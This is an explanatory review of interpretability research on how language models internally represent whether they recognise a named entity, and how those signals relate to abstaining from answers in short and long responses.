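# Known-entity representations in language models and abstention in short and long answers

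## The question and the background it needs

Language models often make false statements about people, places and works they know little about. Developers train them to abstain instead, which means declining to state a fact, in all or part of a response, for lack of knowledge. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, though Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to begin both with an apology. Researchers have found signals inside these models that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot, and have linked those signals to abstention. Most of this work uses short-form questions, where the answer is a single fact. Much ordinary use calls for long-form answers, which state many facts over a paragraph or more. No experiment found so far tracks the same signal in both short and long answers.

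In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked a chat model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and the model declined to answer. Suppose that a user asks the same model for a paragraph on Wilson Brown's career. The name is no more familiar than before, but the model now has perhaps ten facts to supply or decline, and player profiles are a kind of text that it can imitate without any facts at all. Suppose next that the user asks for a paragraph about Michael Jordan and the model, four sentences in, mentions an obscure college teammate along with his height and home town. The user never asked about the teammate. (Both longer requests are illustrations; Ferrando and colleagues worked with one-fact prompts.)

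Models express uncertainty or abstain at different rates in short and long answers, though the size of the difference is hard to say. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models about the same facts in two formats, once alone and once among several facts that a paragraph had to cover, and told them to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. Eight of the ten flagged a larger share of the facts they did not know in short answers than in long ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the opposite, and no model flagged as many as 10% of its unknown facts in either format. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and reported substantially more abstention on short questions than in long open-ended answers. Its long tasks also covered other subjects and required inline citations, so length was not the only difference between the tasks.

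### Three situations

Both requests about Wilson Brown put an unknown entity in the prompt. An entity is a named thing, such as a person, city, film or song. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known when the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown when it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. "Known" therefore describes the model's answers, so a real but obscure entity can count as unknown. Such entities cause more trouble than invented ones. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for invented artworks and research papers and for real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the items were invented. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title doesn't appear consistently in the training data, while an obscure one appears just enough for a guess to sometimes be right.

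In other cases the model recognises an entity's name but doesn't know the attribute in question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the paper, it declined to answer. A signal that tracks whether a name is familiar is little help in the Karpathy case. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also cautions that a model may recognise a name as real and still have nothing usable to say about it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats whether the question is answerable and whether the answer is correct as separate grounds for abstaining.

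A paragraph about Michael Jordan offers many chances for this kind of error, so knowledge has to be assessed one attribute at a time. Yang and colleagues do this by asking the model each short question five times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counting the attribute as unknown if all five answers are wrong. But what a model can recall also depends on the form of the request. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 open models sets of five related questions, first one at a time and then as a single query. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the questions came one at a time. In the combined query, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. They measured correctness and not abstention, but the result means that a model may fail to recall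 a fact in a paragraph even if it "knows" that fact on a short question.

The teammate is a third case, an unknown entity that the model introduces while writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studies fabricated names, dates and citations of this sort. The model has processed Wilson Brown's whole name before it starts its answer, so a recognition signal can influence the first word. But it chooses the teammate's name piece by piece, so a signal at the end of the name comes after the name has been written. To abstain at that point, the model would have to hedge, break off or take something back.

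### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text, so the prompt and the unfinished answer form one sequence. Most studies of recognition look at the entity token, the last token of a name ("Brown" in "Wilson Brown"), because the early layers combine the parts of the name at that position.

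At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Gemma 2 9B, one of the small open models from Google that much of this research uses, has 42 layers. In each layer, a component called an MLP processes the information at one position, and attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

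Attention consists of many heads running in parallel. At each position, each head gives weights to earlier positions and copies information from those with high weight. When a model answers a question about a known player, certain heads in the later layers attend from the end of the prompt to the entity token and copy the requested attribute from it. Ferrando and colleagues call these attribute-extraction heads and found that they attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

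A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off these vectors. The linear probe in Obeso and colleagues' work computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at one token, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is there. It leaves open whether the model does anything with it.

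Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such information without someone first naming the property. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the model as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and an activation $a_j$, which is zero for most inputs. A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. People label latents by looking at the text on which they fire, which is how known-entity and unknown-entity latents got their names. Lindsey and colleagues used a model related to the SAE, with 30 million units that stand in for the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call these units features.

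To steer a model is to add a chosen direction to the residual stream while it runs:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

If abstention rises with $\alpha$, the behaviour is sensitive to that direction. The size of $\alpha$ matters a lot. Ferrando and colleagues set it to around twice the length of the residual-stream vector, which is a large intervention. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, compare such interventions with a latent's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. Their own experiments mostly use a milder edit, copying a latent's value from one prompt into the model's run on another.

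### The argument in four premises

Suppose that developers train a model to abstain on short questions. One line of reasoning predicts that the habit will show up in paragraphs as well:

1. The model carries a signal of whether it recognises an entity.
2. Its choice to abstain on a short question depends on that signal.
3. Training on short questions works by strengthening that dependence.
4. The same signal is present, and the model reads it in the same way, while it writes a paragraph.

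If all four premises hold, abstention should carry over from short answers to long ones, at least for unknown entities. The premises do not imply abstention in the Karpathy case, where the model recognises the name but lacks the fact, so we should expect wrong answers there at both lengths. Abstention might also spread to long answers by some other route, so seeing it there would not prove the premises. If it fails to spread for unknown entities, however, at least one premise must be false for the model in question. Yang and colleagues found that training on long answers helped with short ones, but training on short answers did not help with long ones. This looks like such a failure, but their benchmark scores attributes, many of them presumably attributes of entities the model does recognise, so it partly tests something the premises do not cover.

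Premise 1 is the safest of the four. If it were false, there would be nothing to carry over to long answers, and abstention on short questions would have to depend on something else. The obvious candidate is the spelling of the name, since invented names often look invented. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, classifiers that saw only the characters of a name told real entities from fabricated ones with an AUROC of at most 0.786, which is high for spelling alone, but probes on the activations of four models scored between 0.859 and 0.934. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* controls for the wording of the question by changing only the entity. On questions about capitals, a readout of Gemma 2 2B's internal state identified the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for a measure of uncertainty in the model's output.

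Premise 2 is harder to establish, because a model can carry information that does not affect its output. Lindsey and colleagues traced a pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favours declining to answer unless known-entity features inhibit it, and steering experiments in smaller models give similar evidence. But these interventions were strong, and Lindsey and colleagues took the strengths they needed as a sign that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Che and Li found that steering with the published unknown-entity latent can strongly change abstention, but that setting the latent to values from its natural range barely affects it. If premise 2 fails, the recognition signal is a by-product. An outside monitor could still use it to flag doubtful names, but the model's own abstention would come from somewhere else, and whether that source is active when the model writes a paragraph would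 need separate investigation.

On premise 3, training clearly changes how models respond to unknown names. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Without chat formatting, it guessed pickleball. In its assistant role, which it learns in later training, it apologised and declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found latents in a base model, the version before chat training, that also steer abstention in the chat version. They suggest that chat training repurposes an existing mechanism. These findings fit premise 3 but don't establish it, because training could instead make the model more likely to decline in general, or teach it that one particular style of question permits "I don't know".

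Current training data gives some reason to worry about this. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes abstention training as teaching the model itself both how to answer and when to decline, rather than attaching a separate confidence estimator. What the model learns then depends on which questions are labelled "don't know". For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers had a language model write short factoid questions from source passages, then relabelled as unanswerable those that depend on a particular source or moment in time. Those questions are faulty whatever names they contain. A model could learn to spot the fault without recognizing entities, but a request for a paragraph about Wilson Brown has no such fault.

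Premise 4 makes two claims, and either could fail on its own. The signal might be weak or absent at names that the model writes, since it chose those names and they fit the sentence around them. Or the signal might be present as usual, but the model, in the middle of a fluent sentence, might lack the natural place to decline that the start of a short answer provides. In the first case, better abstention training on short questions would not help in a paragraph, because there would be little or no signal to act on. In the second, a probe could flag the doubtful teammate even as the model went on to give his height. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers performed worse on long text than probes trained on long text, which hints that the model's internal representations change with length. Their probes detect fabricated entities, though, which is different from detecting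 recognition, because a name can be familiar to the model and still be the wrong one.

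## Known-entity and unknown-entity latents

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from two latents in Gemma 2 2B. One fires mainly on names the model can recall facts about, and the other mainly on names it can't. Ferrando and colleagues found them by quizzing the model to learn which entities it knew, then searching published SAEs, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text, for latents whose firing matched the results. They ran the same search on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

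### Searching for the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with a list of attributes for each. The attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams for players, and director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast for films. The researchers turned the attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", had the model complete them, and compared the completions with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right.

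This is a lenient definition of "known". A film counts as known even if the model gets only its director and genre right. Some attributes are also easy to guess, since a city's name often suggests its country. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some entities will be mislabeled because the model guesses an attribute correctly or fails to recall one. They wanted two reasonably distinct groups and did not need a perfect classification.

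They set aside half of the entities for the search and recorded, in every layer, which latents fired at the entity token. For latent $j$ in layer $l$, let $f^{\text{known}}$ be the fraction of known entities on which it fires and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ the fraction of unknown ones. The separation score for detecting unknown entities is the difference:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}.$$

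The score for detecting known entities is the same with the sign reversed. As an invented example, suppose latent A fires on 180 of 200 unknown players and 15 of 300 known players. Its firing rates are 0.90 and 0.05, so its score for detecting unknown entities is 0.85. A score of 1 would mean it fires on every unknown player and no known one, and a score of 0 would mean its firing gives no information about whether a player is known.

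A latent that scores well on players might be responding to something specific to sports names, so Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each of the four entity types and ranked latents by their lowest score. The table continues the invented example.

| Invented scores | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
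| Latent B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Latent A has the better average but is nearly useless on cities, so the rule selects latent B. Before applying the rule, the researchers removed latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens in random text, because those respond to many things besides names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the search picked a known-entity latent in layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent in layer 15. The best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off, and the worst-of-four scores also rise towards the middle of the network. Ferrando and colleagues take this to mean that early layers hold specialised, poorer detectors and middle layers hold general ones. That would make sense, because the early layers are still combining the tokens of the name.

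The latents are decent but not outstanding detectors. Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent on 800 held-out entities.

Another possible explanation is that the latents only track how predictable the current token is, since the later words in a famous name are easy to predict from the earlier ones (after "12 Angry", a model gives "Men" a high probability). Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text by comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token that appeared. The correlations ranged from 0.000 to 0.067, which they call negligible.

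I'd want a stronger test for the known-entity latent, because this one could hardly have given a different result. The latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, so it can't correlate strongly with a variable that varies on every token. Even if the tokens on which it fires were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be at most about $\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994} \approx 0.08$. The measured value was 0.067. The correlation for the unknown-entity latent is zero to three decimal places, although Ferrando and colleagues note that the tokens on which unknown-entity latents fire tend to be somewhat less predictable. Some overlap between predictability and familiarity is expected anyway. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation of 0.70, across 22 models, between the average log-probability a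 model gives to the tokens of an entity's name and the entity's Wikipedia page views.

### Steering the latents and removing them

For the causal tests, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whose developers had trained it to decline some questions. They turned the unfinished sentences into questions, sampled 100 about unknown entities, and counted abstentions by searching the responses for typical phrases, such as claims to lack access to real-time information. Without intervention, the model abstained on some questions of each entity type. They then added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the entity token and at the tokens that end the user's instruction, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

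Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention only slightly, though in individual cases it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

Their sample responses to one question show how imprecise this steering is. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With $\alpha$ at 200, 300 or 400, it said that it lacked the information. At 500 it introduced Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, although he comes from the basketball dataset. At 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name, from 800 to 1,000 it took him for a soccer player called Leo Barnhart, and at 1,200 its reply began with a word fragment. The strengths used in the main experiment are therefore close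 to those at which the model starts to give odd responses.

Ferrando and colleagues also did the reverse and removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. Every matrix that writes into the residual stream gets the edit

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction, written as a row vector of length 1. Each row of $W$ loses its component along $\mathbf{d}$, so no layer can write anything in that direction. The edited model abstained much less. This result avoids one objection to steering, since removal doesn't push any activation to a size the model never produces by itself. But it removes the direction at every layer and every token, along with anything else the model used it for. The drop shows that abstention needs something along this direction and leaves open whether that something is recognition at the entity token, which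 Che and Li's audit gives reason to doubt.

The effects were weaker in the other two models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on questions about known entities. Steering with its unknown-entity latent raised abstention and removing that latent's direction lowered it, but steering with its known-entity latent did not reduce abstention.

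They also asked the model about its own knowledge, using the prompt "Are you sure you know the player…" followed by a name and a request for yes or no. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to known names moved it towards "no", and adding the known-entity direction to unknown names moved it a little further towards "yes". The latents therefore somewhat influence the model's reports of its own knowledge, as well as whether it answers.

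### How the directions change attention

The direction at the name seems to act partly through the attribute-extraction heads, which fetch facts from the entity token. Ferrando and colleagues found these heads with activation patching. They saved the model's internal vectors on a prompt about a known entity, then ran the same prompt with an unknown entity while copying in one saved vector. If the output moved back towards the known entity's attribute (for example, towards the Lakers and away from the Warriors), the copied vector carried relevant information. In Gemma 2 2B, this pointed to heads in the upper layers, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer 20 head promotes "NBA". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "reggae".

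An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query, computed at the position receiving information, with a key computed at each earlier position. Steering at the entity token changes the key there. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to a known name, the heads attended to it less, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name had the opposite effect.

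To check whether any large push would have the same effect, they compared each latent with ten random ones from the same layer, using 100 prompts. They set $\alpha$ to 100 for the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength they used to change abstention, and to 20 for Llama. The table shows how many of the ten random latents each recognition latent beat by a statistically significant margin.

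| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The clear failure is Gemma 2 9B, where the top-ranked unknown-entity latent scored 1 and the second-ranked scored 9. The search for the best detector therefore did not find the latent with the most influence on attention. The signal in this larger model may be spread over several latents, which would also help explain the weaker steering, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

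Lower attention to the name explains why the model has no fact to report, but something else must make it abstain. A model that retrieves no fact can still guess, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about Michael Batkin's sport.

### Familiar, real and correctly spelt

The search could not have selected the unknown-entity latent for detecting things that don't exist, because every entity in the data came from Wikidata and is, errors aside, real. The latent also fires on invented names, though, including Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

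Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated familiarity from existence more deliberately. The study tests four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Brzezinka asked the models a one-sentence question about each name and measured how concentrated the activity of their MLP neurons was before the answer began. This measure distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. If the signal only tracked existence, the AUROC should have been near 0.5 for the second comparison.

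Detecting that an entity is fake doesn't necessarily make a model abstain. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates fake entities from real ones. When the model was asked about the capital of "Norlandia", its top candidate for the next token at layer 25 was "Nor", the beginning of the made-up name, at about 99%. The detection direction lowered the scores of tokens that begin an abstention, and removing it barely changed the prediction.

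Misspelt famous names complicate the definition of "known". Ferrando and colleagues show that the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan". But a model asked which sport Michael Joordan played might well say basketball, and if it gave two correct attributes, the name would count as known. (They don't report what the model answers.) The latent's activation would then conflict with the label used to find it. The most natural reading is that the latent responds to a particular string of tokens, and that the model may still work out who is meant by other means. Che and Li found something similar with aliases. The known-entity latent is more active on a video game's common name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, than on its rare abbreviation, "BFP4F". In that case the model's answers were also less accurate with the rare name, so the weaker activation did correspond to lower accuracy.

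Songs released after a model's training data ends are a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned anything about them. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 of these songs and counted how often each latent fired on their titles.

| Model | Share of titles on which the unknown-entity latent fired | Share on which the known-entity latent fired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
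| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, neither latent fired on at least 41% of the titles, so the absence of an "unknown" signal is poor evidence that the model knows a song. The 22% for Gemma 2 9B is a more worrying kind of error. Some of it may arise because song titles often reuse ordinary phrases or older titles, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. Llama's unknown-entity latent may catch more new songs (76%) partly because it is less selective. It fires on 2.6% of tokens in web text, about five times the rate in Gemma 2 2B.

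### A familiar name with an unknown fact

The third hard case is the Karpathy case, where the word order of the prompt matters. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the title comes before the attribute, and the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The latent's value at "Men" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to the director or the running time, so on prompts like this it cannot reflect whether the model knows the particular attribute. In "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the attribute comes first and could in principle affect the latent's value at the title, but the search didn't select latents for that effect.

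A model can also recognise a name while knowing little about the person. In Brzezinka's study, the measure of familiarity was near its ceiling even in the smallest Bielik model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A strict judge, which required all five answers about an athlete to be correct, accepted that model's answers for none of the 42 famous athletes. It accepted the answers of the models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements. Brzezinka's audit found two abstentions and one hedge in 2,520 sampled answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

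A wrong answer about a familiar name can even resemble successful recall inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B some 12,000 factual prompts. To measure how much each wrong answer depended on the name, they blocked attention to the name and checked how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. Their example is a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He lived there, and his name often appears near the city's, so the model is drawing on something it learned about him. An unassociated hallucination is closer to a blind guess, such as a birthplace for someone the model has learned nothing about.

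Existing detection methods caught unassociated hallucinations, which are blind guesses, fairly well in Llama, with AUROCs of roughly 0.86 to 0.93. For associated hallucinations the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mostly reflect whether it is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. They also sorted subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views and found that associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects. In the least-viewed group, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. In the most-viewed group the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors about the most popular subjects came from real associations. There is no reason to expect an unknown-entity latent to fire on those errors.

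Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of this narrower kind of doubt. They took chat models, dropped the questions the model declined, and compared the remaining correct and incorrect answers. This time they read the residual stream between the question and the answer, after both the name and the attribute had appeared. Because a signal of doubt might be present even when the answer is correct, they compared how strongly each latent was active, using a t-statistic (the difference in average activation divided by its standard error). They again chose the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest. In the original Gemma 2B chat model, one latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, it is active where information is missing, such as in reports that a cause is "under investigation" or that someone's condition "was not disclosed".

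I find the label "uncertainty" reasonable for this latent, but 0.732 is a modest score, and some of it may come from recognition, because the wrong answers include answers about unknown entities, which a familiarity signal would also help detect. The analysis also had to leave out basketball players for this model because it declined nearly all questions about them.

Later work with SAEs hasn't settled on a single signal of this kind. *HalluSAE* (2026) builds a detector from many features in a dictionary of about 131,000 and links individual features to specific errors, such as shifted numbers or confused entities. By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the features separating abstentions from wrong answers concern style, such as hedging, polite phrasing and apology, and found no feature in its dictionary that marks an invented answer.

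### Whether recognition comes in degrees

The method Ferrando and colleagues used would make recognition look all-or-nothing, as it does in their experiments, even if it were graded. Their separation score counts whether a latent fires and ignores how strongly. Their labels leave out entities with one correct attribute, which are the most likely to fall between known and unknown.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka's follow-up to the Bielik study, includes entities between the well-known and the invented. It uses 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten equal groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to tell names in the three most-viewed groups from invented names. The probe gives every entity a familiarity score.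 The scores should rise with page views if recognition comes in degrees, but should be about the same for all the names a model recognises if recognition is all-or-nothing. The study uses Spearman's $\rho$ to measure how closely the scores follow page views, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model family | Polish training | $\rho$ between familiarity score and page views |
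|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Polish-focused from the start | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Further Polish training of general models | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 (2 models) | No Polish focus | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | No Polish focus | about 0 to 0.11 |

The pattern follows Polish training more closely than model size. $\rho$ stays near zero for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the other companies' general models they were built from, and Polish training raised $\rho$ from 0.102 to 0.277 in one and from 0.193 to 0.359 in the other.

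Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may have low figures because they know too few of these entities for degrees of recognition to appear, so the figures don't show that recognition is all-or-nothing in these models. Qwen3 14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even for the most-viewed tenth of the names, while the accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model rose steadily from 6% in the least-viewed tenth to 68% in the most-viewed. The graded signal appears where the model's knowledge is also graded. All four families could tell real names from invented ones, so a model can apparently have a coarse signal without the finer one.

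How much to trust this depends partly on how well page views reflect what a model saw in training. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that how often an entity appears in OLMo's public training data correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. Brzezinka trained the probe on the most-viewed names, so its score partly reflects popularity. But the score also captures something else, since it still helped predict wrong answers for the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type.

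The choice of names also changes the result. In a pilot with the earlier famous and obscure names, the average correlation was 0.75, well above any value in the table. Famous names are easy to rank above obscure ones, but the many moderately known names in between are harder to rank.

The score depends more on the name than on the wording around it. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the names unchanged, probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for telling famous names from invented ones. When the test also used names the probe had not seen in training, the Bielik models kept at least 98%, but the two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

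The Polish study suggests that a model has no natural point at which an entity changes from unknown to known. It does not show that the two latents in Gemma 2 2B are graded in the same way, because it trained probes on other models and read them at the end of the question instead of at the name. A model that abstains based on a graded signal needs a cut-off somewhere along it, and steering in the same study moved abstention in Gemma 4 up or down with the steering strength. It is harder to find out where the cut-off lies in an unsteered model, and whether it is the same for a film's director as for its running time. The half-known entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded would be good test cases.

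## The default "can't answer" pathway

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, unless it recognises the person or topic in the question. Some of the model's internal features favour declining and are active in any conversation with a user. Features for familiar people and topics inhibit them. If a name activates the inhibiting features but the model doesn't know the fact it was asked for, it may invent one.

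### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows some of the steps that led a model to one particular token. Each node is a feature, and each edge is the influence of one feature on another. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues drew their graphs for a replacement model, in which features stand in for the MLP neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, introduces the cross-layer transcoder that provides these features. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLPs do to a vector, so it can link features in one layer to features in later ones.

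The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add an error term wherever it departs from the original. They also copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed. The total input to a feature $t$ is then a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} + r_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt, and $r_t$ is everything else, including the error terms. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is one edge, which is positive if $s$ helps activate $t$ and negative if $s$ inhibits it. The researchers trace back from a chosen token, discard nodes and edges with little influence, and sort the remaining features by hand into groups, which they give names such as "known answer".

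The method holds attention fixed, so its graphs can show what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this limitation with a French prompt about the opposite of "small", where a crucial interaction seemed to work by redirecting attention. The limitation matters for abstention because the recognition directions in Gemma 2 2B change how strongly later heads attend to a name, and the method would miss a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

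Graphs also have a blind spot, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out in a review of the method. A graph traces the causes of the output that a model produced and leaves out whatever stopped it from producing another. This makes the default "can't answer" pathway hard to see when recognition has switched it off.

Because a graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. They test it by forcing groups of features up or down in Haiku. Their intervention method guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

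### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Its reply began with "I apologize", and they traced the graph back from "I". One pathway runs from sports-related features and pushes the model to name a sport. A stronger one runs through the "can't answer" features, which fire on other text when an assistant questions the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

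The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that fire on user-assistant conversations in general, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the pathway a default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names. The label "unknown name" is an inference, because these features fire consistently on last names and only their place in the graph suggests that they signal unfamiliarity.

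When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model correctly answered basketball. The researchers traced back from the "can't answer" features instead of from "Basketball", because a graph traced from the answer would show little about a default that was no longer active. All of the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin question. Features specific to Michael Jordan inhibited them, as did more general "known answer" and "known entity" features, which the Jordan features activate.

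With letters in place of groups of features, the arrangement amounts to roughly

$$c = \max(0,\; d + u - k),$$

where $c$ is the activity of the "can't answer" features, $d$ is the constant push from the conversation format, $u$ is the push from the "unknown name" features, and $k$ is the inhibition that comes with recognition. This is a simplification, and Lindsey and colleagues don't fit any such formula. Recognition also inhibits the "unknown name" features, so it lowers $c$ both directly and by lowering $u$.

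For Batkin, the "known answer" group was active at 28% of its level on the Jordan question, which was too little to suppress the default. An apology that opens with "I" can also come from a different pathway. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the graph for its "I" ran through features for harmful requests.

### Forcing the features up and down

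The table shows what happened to the first token of the reply when Lindsey and colleagues changed one group at a time. Strengths are multiples of the group's ordinary activation, and a minus sign means they pushed the activation below zero.

| Group changed | Question | Strength | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Batkin | – | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| "Can't answer" | Batkin | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
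| "Known answer" | Batkin | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| "Unknown name" | Batkin | −20× | Chess 88%, apology 1% |
| None | Jordan | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| "Can't answer" | Jordan | +20× | Apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| "Known answer" | Jordan | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| "Unknown name" | Jordan | +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin question made the model name a sport, and chess ranked first each time. Chess was already the most likely sport without any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%. This suggests that the interventions revealed a guess that the sports pathway had already produced and the default pathway was suppressing.

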